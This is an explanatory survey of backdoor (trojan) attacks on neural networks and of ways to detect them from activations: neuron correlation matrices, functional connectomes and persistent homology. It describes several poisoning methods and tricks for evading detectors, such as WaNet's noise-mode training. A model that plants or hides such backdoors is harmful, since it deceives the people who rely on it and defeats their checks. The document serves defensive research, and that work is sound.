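# Detecting backdoor shortcuts in neural network activations: which representation summaries reveal them

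## Backdoors, shortcuts and the activations they leave behind

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network answers normally unless an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. A trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image, a slight warp of the whole image, or a phrase in a text. Security researchers also call backdoors trojans and the affected networks trojaned networks. A backdoored network scores about as well on ordinary test data as one without a backdoor, so measuring its accuracy does not expose the backdoor.

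Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of tampering. Some researchers examine the network's activations, the values its neurons take while it processes an input. An image classifier can produce many thousands of activations for a single picture, too many to read directly, so detectors condense them into numbers, vectors or diagrams called representation summaries. Correlations between neurons are one such summary, and a score for how similarly two networks treat the same images is another. The summaries differ in which backdoors they miss and in what a defender needs in order to compute them.

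### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack in the form most later work follows. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network or downloads one already trained. The malicious trainer picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies a false label and trains the network on these copies together with the original data. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. The network keeps the architecture the customer specified, and the backdoor is entirely in the learned weights.

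The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ], where f is the network, T adds the trigger to an input x, and y is the true label. The condition y ≠ target excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, since the network would give them that label without any trigger.

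Gu and colleagues tested their attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, for all 90 ways of changing one digit to another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor. At most 0.09% of triggered images received a label other than the attacker's. On American road signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note caused the network to classify about 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs.

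An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90%, without knowing the network's architecture or seeing the rest of its training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that an attacker who holds the finished network can instead edit its weights directly. Data poisoning remains the common method, and it explains why backdoors resemble shortcuts, a more familiar fault.

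### Why the result counts as shortcut learning

A shortcut is a decision rule that fits the training data through an easy cue instead of the intended features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from rules that memorise the training set, which fail on any new data, and from the intended rule, which works everywhere. A shortcut does well on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails when conditions change. The paper's examples include a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach, and a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and did poorly on scans from hospitals it had not seen.

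A backdoor fits this definition, except that the attacker supplies the cue. In a poisoned training set, the rule "if the patch is there, answer with the target label" is short and always right. Everything else in a mislabelled picture points to a different answer, so the patch is the only simple explanation of the label. For detection, it matters that a backdoored network also learns the intended rule and uses it on every input without a trigger. The cow network, by contrast, uses grass in place of the cow's shape, so its accuracy drops when the background changes.

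Turner and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence for calling a backdoor a shortcut. They restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, so the trigger patch appeared only on pictures that belonged to the target class. The attack mostly failed. Even with 25% of the target class's images poisoned, the success rate passed 50% for only one class. The network could classify those pictures by their contents, with little need for the patch.

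Turner and colleagues then made the same pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger. They either used an image generator to shift each picture partway towards a wrong class or made small pixel changes computed to raise a separate network's error. The labels still looked right to a person, and the attack now worked. Training adjusts the weights most for examples the network gets wrong, so these pictures had a large influence, and the trigger was their easiest feature to learn.

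Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. After training, a hat on another animal or object pushed the network's answer towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training data. They conclude that every defence depends on some assumption and fails where that assumption does not hold. Many detectors that read activations rely on triggered and clean inputs being separated in the network's internal representation, and an attacker who knows this can train the network so that the two overlap.

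### The attacks

Later attackers varied the trigger to get past human inspectors and automatic detectors. Eight kinds recur in the detection literature.

- BadNets stamps the same small patch on every poisoned image and changes its label.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. The result is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original, k the added picture (a cartoon, or random noise) and α its share.
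- The label-consistent attack puts the trigger on hard-to-classify images that keep their correct label, as described above.
- Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, class it among attacks that hide behind ordinary optical effects.
- Physical triggers are real objects in front of the camera, such as sunglasses or stickers. They work well under many conditions, but Abbasi and colleagues report that placement, viewpoint and image quality affect them.
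- The input-aware attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran also trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another image, so that a defender who recovers one trigger cannot reuse it.
- ISSBA, the attack of *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), hides a short string that stands for the target label in each image, as faint noise that varies from image to image.
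- WaNet bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth pattern and adds no new content at all.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, found that ordinary poisoning with warped images taught the network to respond to pixel-level traces of the warping, which made the backdoor easy for an existing defence to catch. So they warped 10% of the training images with the chosen pattern and gave them the target label, then warped another 20% with randomly disturbed versions of the pattern and kept their correct labels, so that only the exact warp predicted the target. People asked to tell altered images from originals misjudged 28% of the images, compared with less than 8% for each of four earlier attacks.

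All eight kinds of attack leave accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) trained 70 networks with each attack and 70 clean ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The clean networks classified 91.5% of ordinary test images correctly on average, and the backdoored groups averaged between 90.4% and 94.4%. The average attack success rate ranged from 84% for Blended to nearly 100% for ISSBA.

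### The activation matrix

Gu and colleagues already saw traces of the backdoor inside their networks. In the road-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the picture for local patterns) became active only when the trigger was present. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such early filters in the road-sign network, perhaps because its trigger appeared at many sizes and angles and the network built its detector over several layers.

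Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, argued that a backdoor shortcut should make the activations of neurons in deep layers, near the output, rise and fall together with those of a few neurons in shallow layers, near the input. A patch is a small local pattern, so shallow neurons can detect it, and the network's final answer then depends heavily on whether they do. Zheng and colleagues observed these links in backdoored networks. There is less reason to expect such links when the trigger is a warp spread across the whole image.

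To test claims like this one, a researcher records the activations in an n × m activation matrix, with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the m neurons. Entry (i, j) is the value of neuron j on input i. Some detectors use a separate matrix for each layer, while others combine neurons from the whole network in one matrix. The summaries come from three kinds of comparison.

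Comparing columns shows which neurons behave alike, because two neurons that fire on the same inputs have similar columns, wherever they are in the network. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons, and 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million pairs.

Comparing rows shows which inputs produce similar activations. Suppose the target class is "dog" and the training set contains both real dogs and cats with a patch that are falsely labeled "dog". The network classifies both as dogs, but it may use different evidence for each, in which case the rows for the class form two clusters.

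The third comparison is between the matrices of two networks. The researcher feeds both networks the same inputs in the same order, so the rows match. The columns generally do not match, because neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in a separately trained network, and the two networks may have different numbers of neurons. Similarity scores avoid this problem by measuring whether both networks place the same pictures close together and the same pictures far apart.

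All of this depends on which inputs supply the rows. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean images, so its column shows almost nothing unusual unless some rows come from triggered images or from others that happen to activate it. Zheng and colleagues first computed their correlations on the full training data, including the poisoned examples. For the realistic case, with only a handful of clean images for each network, they then made extra inputs by altering those images one pixel or small patch at a time.

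### Three detection tasks and what each one needs

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different jobs, and a good result on one says little about the others.

| Task | Decision | When it arises | What the defender normally has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level detection | Does this network contain a backdoor? | Before deployment | The network and some trusted inputs |
| Input-level detection | Does this input carry a trigger? | While the network is in use | The network, the incoming input and some trusted inputs |
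| Finding poisoned training examples | Which examples did the attacker alter? | During or after training | The whole training set, poisoned part included |

Trusted inputs, which the defender knows to be free of triggers, are the easiest data for a defender to supply. In the first TrojAI round, each network came with about 200 clean images. A defender who had known triggered inputs would already know that there was a backdoor. Researchers use triggered inputs to study what a backdoor does to activations, so their results come from a more favourable situation than a defender would normally face.

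The poisoned training set also contains triggered inputs, but nothing marks them as triggered. Only someone who trains the network, or receives the training data with it, can use them. Nguyen and Tran set aside defences that need the training data because, in their scenario, the customer receives a finished network from a third party. TrojAI likewise concentrated on model-level detection because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

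Some methods need a reference model, a second network that the defender believes to be clean. The defender may have one if the suspect network was adapted from a well-known public model. Reese and colleagues observe that detection then becomes much easier, because the defender can examine what changed. A network trained from scratch has no such original, and a separate clean network for the same task will also differ from it for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

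The most demanding requirement is a collection of many networks, each labelled as clean or backdoored. The defender computes a summary for each network and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. TrojAI built 19,264 models for its test rounds, about half of them with backdoors. Its first image round released 1,000 models for training, and a language-model round in 2024 released 12. The classifier also learns only from the attacks in its collection, and a real attacker can use a different one.

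### AUC, and why a significant difference is not enough

A detector usually produces a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how good the score is without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of backdoored cases above the threshold against the share of clean cases above it as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a random backdoored case scores higher than a random clean one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, but found that teams spent considerable effort adjusting their stated probabilities. It switched to AUC to focus on how well a detector tells backdoored cases from clean ones.

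Many studies of activations report a significance test showing that a summary of the activations has a different average in backdoored and clean networks. This shows only that the averages differ, but someone judging a single network needs to know how far the two groups overlap.

If a summary's average differs by 0.3 standard deviations between 200 clean and 200 backdoored networks, the standard error of that difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 standard deviations. The difference is therefore three standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.003, a clear result by most journals' standards.

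If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, the AUC has a simple formula. Subtract the score of a random clean network from that of a random backdoored one. The result is also normal, its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The AUC is the chance that it comes out positive:

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for backdoored networks, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for clean ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example this gives Φ(0.3 / √2) = Φ(0.21), or about 0.58. A threshold halfway between the two means would classify 56% of the networks correctly. A threshold that flags only 5% of the clean networks would catch about 9% of the backdoored ones.

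Adding more networks does not raise the AUC. With 2,000 in each group, the difference between the averages grows to more than nine standard errors and the p-value is close to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.58. An AUC of 0.9 would require the averages to be about 1.8 standard deviations apart.

The formula is useful when a study reports means and standard deviations but no AUC, though it is only approximate when the scores are skewed. It also shows that a statistically significant difference between groups does not guarantee good detection. Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean networks with 70 backdoored ones and found differences significant at the 99% level. With groups of that size and equal spreads, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations is enough to reach that level, and it corresponds to an AUC of only 0.62. Zheng and colleagues measured their detector's AUC separately, on networks it had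 to classify as clean or backdoored.

AUC does not depend on how rare backdoors are, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one downloaded network in a hundred has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these while flagging 5% of clean networks. About 85% of its alarms would then be false.

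## Pairwise correlations between neurons

A neuron correlation matrix measures how closely the activations of each pair of neurons in a network rise and fall together over a set of inputs. It is the most direct way to look for a link between neurons that detect a trigger and neurons that produce the attacker's answer. It compares neurons, which are the columns of the activation matrix, whereas methods based on the covariance within one class look for unusual groups of inputs.

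### From activations to correlations

Let a_ki be the value of neuron i on input k, and let ā_i be that neuron's average over all n inputs. The Pearson correlation between neurons i and j is

r_ij = Σₖ (a_ki − ā_i)(a_kj − ā_j) / √( Σₖ (a_ki − ā_i)² · Σₖ (a_kj − ā_j)² )

The numerator is large when both neurons exceed their averages on the same inputs. The denominator removes the effect of scale, so the correlation always lies between −1 and 1. We can compute the correlations for all pairs at once by subtracting the mean from each column of the activation matrix, then dividing each centered column by the square root of its sum of squares. This gives a matrix Z, and the correlation matrix is R = ZᵀZ. For m neurons, R is an m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal, and it covers m(m − 1)/2 distinct pairs.

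The formula doesn't depend on the wiring, so it applies to any two neurons, even if one is in the second layer and the other in the seventeenth. In one set of runs, Zheng and colleagues used matrices of 1,496 neurons, or about 1.1 million pairs. They define correlation slightly more generally, as Ψ(i, j) / √(Ψ(i, i) Ψ(j, j)), where Ψ averages some bounded measure of joint activity over the inputs. This is Pearson's formula if the measure is the product of the two activations after subtracting their means.

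If a neuron gives the same value on every input, its correlation with any other neuron is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. A neuron that detects the trigger may give a constant value on clean images.

### Why a backdoor might show, and on which inputs

Zheng and colleagues treat strongly correlated neurons as connected even where no direct connection exists, following the neuroscience adage "neurons that fire together, wire together". They compare the backdoor's link between a shallow neuron and a deep one to a reflex arc.

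A simple model shows how strong the correlation would be. Suppose that each of the two neurons jumps by d when the trigger is present and otherwise varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of the inputs carries the trigger, the jump adds p(1 − p)d² to each neuron's variance and the same amount to their covariance, so

r = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

With d = 5, the correlation is 0.86 when 50% of the inputs are triggered, 0.80 when 20% are, and 0.20 when 1% are. It is zero when no inputs are triggered, so a defender who has only clean images would find no correlation, however strong the backdoor is.

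The one-pixel and small-patch changes that Zheng and colleagues make to clean images are a way around this, because some may partly activate a trigger detector. But a single altered pixel is only a small part of most patch triggers and has little in common with a warp of the whole image.

The accuracy of the estimated correlations also depends on the number of inputs, n. Between two unrelated neurons, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 images. Zheng and colleagues prove that every entry of the correlation matrix is probably within ε of its true value once n passes a bound that grows with 1/ε² but only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The proof assumes independent inputs, so it does not cover thousands of altered copies of a few images. The true value also depends on the kind of input, so more clean images only improve the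 estimate of the correlation on clean images, which may be zero.

### The correlation baseline

Zheng and colleagues built a simple baseline for their topological detector to test whether the correlation matrix alone was enough to detect backdoors. They reduced each network's matrix to eight numbers and trained a classifier on these numbers, using networks labelled clean or backdoored.

Five of the numbers are the largest singular values of the matrix, which measure the strongest patterns of activity that neurons share. A block of k neurons that have correlation r with one another and zero with every other neuron produces a singular value of 1 + (k − 1)r. The other three are Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which Zheng and colleagues computed after thresholding the matrix at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its entries.

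The tests of the baseline used five collections of networks, with about half the networks backdoored. Two collections used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and three used CIFAR-10. The architectures included LeNet-5, a small early image classifier, and the much deeper ResNet and DenseNet. In the first four collections, the attacker put a small mark shaped like a reversed λ in a random corner of images from one class and relabelled them as another, with a poisoning rate of 20%. The fifth used the label-consistent attack. Each repeat used 80% of the networks for training and 20% for testing, and the ± figures give the spread over five repeats.

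| Networks | Number | AUC of the baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 140 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 120 | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.72 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, label-consistent attack | 111 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 |

Each test group had only 22 to 28 networks. At that size, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random varies by about 0.11 or 0.12 between splits. Averaging over five splits reduces this only somewhat, because the splits reuse the same networks. The two MNIST results are therefore hard to tell from guessing, and the DenseNet result is weak.

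Even so, the eight-number baseline had a higher AUC on four of the five collections than all three published detectors that Zheng and colleagues also ran. On the fifth, the MNIST ResNets, it fell behind ULP, which reached 0.71. ULP feeds every network a set of specially optimised test images. The other two detectors were Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger, and DFTND, which compares a network's response to clean and adversarially altered images.

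Zheng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut "cannot be directly captured by inspecting the correlation matrix". The last row of the table contradicts this, because on label-consistent attacks the baseline ranked every backdoored network above every clean one. The same sentence appeared in the June 2021 preprint, which reported results for only the first four collections. The conference version added the fifth collection and kept the sentence, which may explain the mismatch.

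The sentence is also too strong for the other four collections. The topological detector scored between 0.89 and 0.97 on them using features from the same kind of matrix, so the matrices contained the information, which was lost when they were reduced to eight numbers.

Zheng and colleagues do not investigate why the label-consistent networks were so easy to recognise. This attack puts its trigger in all four corners of hard-to-classify pictures, which could alter what many neurons learn. An unintended difference in how the two groups were trained could also have raised the AUC. The perfect score applies only to the attack and architecture the classifier was trained on.

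### How a few strong correlations disappear in the total

Simple arithmetic explains the baseline's poor results. A network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs of neurons. Suppose a backdoor links five shallow neurons to five deep ones with a correlation of 0.9, and the remaining correlations have a root mean square of 0.1.

- The backdoor accounts for 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, whose squared correlations add up to 25 × 0.81 = 20.25.
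- Without the backdoor, those pairs would contribute about 25 × 0.01 = 0.25.
- All 499,500 pairs together contribute about 4,995 without the backdoor.
- The backdoor therefore raises the sum by 20 / 4,995, or about 0.4%.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared correlations, so it rises by only about 0.2%. In practice, the five shallow neurons would also correlate with one another, as would the five deep ones, adding 20 more pairs. If those pairs also have correlations of 0.9, the sum rises by 0.7% in total. Thresholding helps little, because even a cutoff at the 75th percentile keeps a quarter of the entries, about 125,000 pairs.

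The norm varies by more than 0.2% among clean networks. If its standard deviation were 2%, a rise of 0.2% would be a tenth of a standard deviation, and the AUC would be Φ(0.1 / √2), or 0.53.

Singular values are better at revealing a small block of correlated neurons. Ten neurons that all correlate at 0.9 produce a singular value of about 9, which would stand out in a network without other structure. But trained classifiers have plenty, such as groups of neurons that respond to the same class. Fifty neurons that correlate at only 0.4 produce a singular value of about 20, so five such groups would push the backdoor's singular value out of the top five.

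By this reasoning, the baseline works only where a backdoor changes correlations throughout the network. That is consistent with its AUC of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 ResNets. Zheng and colleagues also noted that neurons in their backdoored networks were more correlated on average, and they suggest this is because learning the trigger keeps more neurons active. The narrow shallow-to-deep link may be less common than the general argument implies. Zheng and colleagues fed networks only triggered images and examined the strongest loops of correlated neurons. They found clearly long links between layers in about 10 of 70 backdoored networks.

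### What Pearson correlation leaves out

Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two neurons. If a deep neuron responds to both very high and very low values of a shallow one, their correlation can be zero even though the deep neuron depends entirely on the shallow one. Correlation can also miss dependence on a combination of neurons. If a deep neuron fires when exactly one of two shallow neurons is active, and each shallow neuron is active half the time, independently of the other, then the deep neuron has zero correlation with each of them.

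In *Functional Network*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) considered mutual information, which also registers nonlinear dependence, and partial correlation, which removes the influence of other neurons. They chose Pearson correlation because estimates of mutual information are inaccurate and partial correlation is hard to estimate for so many neurons.

The treatment of negative correlations also matters. A backdoor may work partly by suppressing the neurons for the correct class, which makes their correlation with the trigger detector strongly negative. Zheng and colleagues define the distance between two neurons as 1 − r, which puts such a pair very far apart. Zhang and colleagues use the absolute value of r, which puts the same pair close together.

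### Variation between clean networks

A detector has to separate the effect of a backdoor from everything else that changes the correlation matrix. Zheng and colleagues suspected that direct inspection was insufficient because models and data vary so much.

Random starting weights are one source of variation. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) compared copies of the language model BERT trained from three random seeds on the same restaurant and business reviews. Their internal representations differed, but the layers formed much the same blocks in all three. Coarse summaries of the correlation matrix may be similarly stable. Zhang and colleagues trained groups of 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights and found little variation within a group.

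Training methods had a larger effect in their experiments. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, shifted the summaries enough to tell the groups apart. Larger differences between models are even easier to detect. *FNF* (2026) uses a technique from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that are active together in large language models, then compares their activity to decide whether two models belong to the same family.

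These results suggest that a classifier used for model-level detection could mistake an unfamiliar training method for a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues kept the architecture and dataset fixed within each collection, but a defender who downloads a network may not know how its maker trained it.

### Functional networks and connectomes

Neuroscientists have long used correlations between brain regions to map which regions work together. These maps are called functional networks or functional connectomes. Several groups have applied the idea to artificial networks, summarising the same matrix in other ways.

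Zhang and colleagues turn the matrix into a graph with neurons as nodes. They take absolute correlations, choose the strongest set of links that connects every neuron without forming a loop, and then add the next strongest links until the graph reaches a chosen density, for example 2.5% of all pairs. They describe the graph by quantities such as these:

- Global efficiency is the average of 1/l over all pairs of neurons, where l is the number of steps on the shortest path between them.
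- The clustering coefficient is the share of a neuron's neighbours that are also linked to one another, averaged over all neurons.
- The small-world coefficient is (C/C_random) / (L/L_random), where C is the clustering coefficient, L the average shortest path, and "random" marks the values for a comparable random graph. A value above 1 means tight local groups with short routes between them.

All the networks Zhang and colleagues tested had small-world coefficients above 1. Batch normalisation raised efficiency and lowered clustering, and dropout did the opposite. A shallow-to-deep shortcut should shorten paths and so raise efficiency, but they did not test backdoored networks. In the example with 1,000 neurons, a density of 2.5% keeps about 12,500 links. The 25 backdoor links are 0.2% of these, which is still a small share but much larger than their 0.005% share of all pairs.

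Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, keep all the absolute correlations, so they don't have to choose a density. They trained 80 networks on MNIST with four different training methods, then clustered them to see whether the clusters matched the methods. They measured this by purity, the share of networks that belong to the majority group of their cluster. Clustering on the raw matrix entries reached a purity of 0.32, about what random grouping would give, while clustering on their topological summary reached 0.78. Raw entries do poorly because the neurons of separately trained networks do not correspond. Singular values and norms avoid this problem because they do not depend on the order of the neurons.

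Songdechakraiwut and Wu also computed a separate connectome for each class of input. The best topological methods grouped these by class with a purity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so a single network's correlation matrix changes noticeably with the input images. A defender can compare two networks only by using the same mix of inputs for both.

The mismatch between neurons disappears when all the matrices come from one network. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) computed a matrix for each text that a language model read by correlating the activations of one layer's neurons across the text's tokens (words or pieces of words). A linear model given the raw matrix entries predicted how well the language model would predict the text, with an R² of about 0.85. A linear model given the activations themselves reached about 0.4. With only 1% of the correlations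 kept, R² stayed above 0.6, so most of the useful information was in a small number of strong correlations.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also used the matrices to tell true answers from false ones. A defender could use the same design for input-level detection, with one matrix for each incoming prompt, but would need prompts already labelled as triggered to train it in the same way.

### Later uses against backdoors

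Later work on backdoors has mostly used correlations as one part of other methods. For example, Dolatabadi and colleagues applied the topological features of Zheng and colleagues to eight kinds of attack.

*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi, 2023) comes closest to using the neuron correlations themselves, but it treats low correlation, rather than high, as suspicious. It reduces the output of each convolutional filter to its overall magnitude and correlates this with the other filters in the same layer on clean images. This is compatible with looking for high correlations, because a filter devoted to the trigger correlates weakly with its neighbours on clean images but can still fire together with deep neurons once the trigger appears.

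Their score for each filter is

√( saliency / (correlation × activation) ) × spectral norm

Saliency measures how much the filter's weights affect the network's error, activation is the filter's average magnitude on clean images, and the spectral norm is the most that the filter's weights can amplify an input. In tests with four attacks on CIFAR-10, using ten clean images, removing the highest-scoring filters cut the attack success rate by more than 50% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3 to 7%. The score combines four quantities, so this result does not show how much the correlations contributed. With ten images, unrelated filters have correlations of about 0.3 in either direction by chance.

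*TEN-GUARD* (2024) also uses a Pearson matrix, but its entries compare whole networks. The method breaks the activations of many networks into shared components, then flags any network whose components correlate significantly with those of a known backdoored one. Among 38 ResNet-50 networks from TrojAI, it flagged 19 of the 22 backdoored ones and 3 of the 16 clean ones.

No one seems to have tested the direct baseline a second time. Zheng and colleagues left it out when they tested their topological detector on TrojAI networks, and no published study appears to have tried it on WaNet, the input-aware attack or other backdoors without a fixed patch.

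## How persistent homology turns correlations into loops and components

The eight-number baseline reduced each correlation matrix to norms and singular values, which retain little information about how the strong correlations are arranged. Persistent homology starts from the same matrix and describes that arrangement. It treats neurons as points, joins the most strongly correlated pairs first, and records the thresholds at which groups of neurons merge and loops of neurons appear and fill in.

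### Joining neurons from the strongest correlation down

With the distance 1 − ρ that Zheng and colleagues use, where ρ is the correlation between two neurons, perfectly correlated neurons are at distance 0, uncorrelated neurons at 1, and perfectly opposed neurons at 2. A threshold t then rises from 0, and at each value the construction contains:

- every neuron, as a point
- an edge between any two neurons whose distance is at most t
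- a filled triangle for any three neurons whose three distances are all at most t.

A triangle therefore enters when its longest edge does. The points, edges and triangles are simplices, a collection of them is a simplicial complex, and this growing sequence of complexes is a Vietoris–Rips filtration.

A filtration uses every possible cutoff in turn. Using a single cutoff would be simpler, but it is hard to choose one well. In *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex*, a review of these methods for neuroscientists, Giusti, Ghrist and Bassett (2016) argue that a single cutoff also discards most of the information in the correlations, including weak effects that may matter.

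At first each neuron is its own component. When an edge joins two components, one of them "dies" at that threshold. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (Mémoli and Singhal, 2019) gives an example with three points, where the distance from a to b is 0.4, from b to c 0.6, and from a to c 0.7. For neurons, these distances would mean correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Points a and b merge at 0.4, and c joins them at 0.6. The edge from a to c merges nothing, because the two points are already in the same component. This merging process is the same as single-linkage clustering, a standard way of grouping data.

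One component never dies, so m neurons produce m − 1 deaths. In a network of 1,000 neurons, 999 of the 499,500 correlations determine all the deaths. These 999 correlations are the links of the tree that connects every neuron using the strongest correlations available.

### A loop of four neurons

Suppose four neurons have correlations of 0.6 around a ring (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1) and 0.3 across it (1–3 and 2–4). At a distance threshold of 0.4, the four edges of the ring appear and enclose a hole. The two diagonals appear at 0.7. Each triangle has a diagonal as its longest side, so the triangles also appear at 0.7 and fill the hole. The loop has a birth of 0.4, a death of 0.7 and a persistence of 0.3, the difference between the two.

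If the same six correlations are rearranged so that both 0.3 pairs include neuron 4, no loop persists. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 all correlate with one another at 0.6, so their edges and the triangle between them appear together at a threshold of 0.4. Neuron 4 is connected only to neuron 3 until the threshold reaches 0.7, when its other two edges and their triangles appear together.

| | Ring | Rearranged |
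|---|---|---|
| Pairs with correlation 0.6 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 |
| Pairs with correlation 0.3 | 1–3, 2–4 | 1–4, 2–4 |
| Mean correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frobenius norm | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| Singular values | 2.50, 0.70, 0.70, 0.10 | 2.52, 0.80, 0.40, 0.27 |
| Deaths of components | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Lasting loop | From 0.4 to 0.7 | None |

The two arrangements have the same mean and norm but different singular values. However, the largest singular value differs by less than 1%, and the baseline kept only the five largest singular values of a whole network.

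A computer finds the loop by a kind of Gaussian elimination. The algorithm lists all simplices in order of entry and gives each one a column that marks its boundary, which is the two ends of an edge or the three sides of a triangle. It then adds earlier columns to later ones, with 1 + 1 = 0, until no two nonzero columns have their last mark in the same row. In the ring, edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 join components, and 4–1 closes the loop. Diagonal 1–3 then enters and creates a smaller loop, which triangle 1-2-3 immediately fills. The next triangle, 1-3-4, has sides 1–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Adding the column of triangle 1-2-3 to its column cancels the diagonal and leaves 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, the edges of the original loop. The last of these to enter was 4–1, so the algorithm pairs it with triangle 1-3-4, and their entry thresholds are the loop's birth and death.

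In general, a cycle is a set of edges that meets every neuron an even number of times. Two cycles count as the same loop if they differ only by the boundaries of triangles already present. The number of separate loops at a given threshold is

β₁ = dim ker ∂₁ − rank ∂₂

where ∂₁ is the matrix of edge boundaries and ∂₂ the matrix of triangle boundaries. The first term counts independent cycles, and the second counts those that triangles have filled.

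### What kind of wiring makes a loop last

As the four-neuron example shows, a lasting loop needs strong correlations between neighbouring neurons and weak ones between neurons on opposite sides. If every neuron in a set correlates strongly with every other, triangles fill the whole set at once and no loop lasts. The five shallow and five deep neurons of the earlier example, all correlated at 0.9, would merge very early and form no loop among themselves. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe loops as sets of neurons that are highly correlated with one another and often active together, which is only partly right because it omits the need for weak correlations across the loop.

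A backdoor shortcut could still form a loop with the rest of the network. If a chain of correlations through the intermediate layers already links a shallow neuron to a deep one, a direct correlation between the two closes the chain into a loop. The loop persists as long as neurons on opposite sides of it are only weakly correlated. Without the chain, the direct correlation would only join two components.

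Loops with few neurons also cannot appear at a low threshold and persist over a wide range. In a ring of four neurons with correlation r between neighbors and c between opposite neurons, one eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 − 2r + c. This eigenvalue cannot be negative, so c is at least 2r − 1, and the loop dies at no more than twice its birth threshold. With r = 0.9, the loop appears at 0.1 and has filled in by 0.2. A highly persistent loop requires either moderate correlations or more neurons.

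### The persistence diagram and its features

A persistence diagram plots each component or loop as a point, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical axis. Components and loops whose points are far above the diagonal last longest, and those close to it may be noise. Zheng and colleagues reduce a network's diagrams to 12 numbers and train a small neural network to classify networks from these numbers. They include the mean death time of components, the maximum persistence of loops, and the average midpoint between birth and death. Dolatabadi and colleagues use the mean persistence of all loops or of the five most persistent ones.

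Like singular values, these features do not depend on the order of the neurons, but they do depend on the number of neurons sampled, because each neuron in a larger sample is more likely to have another neuron close to it.

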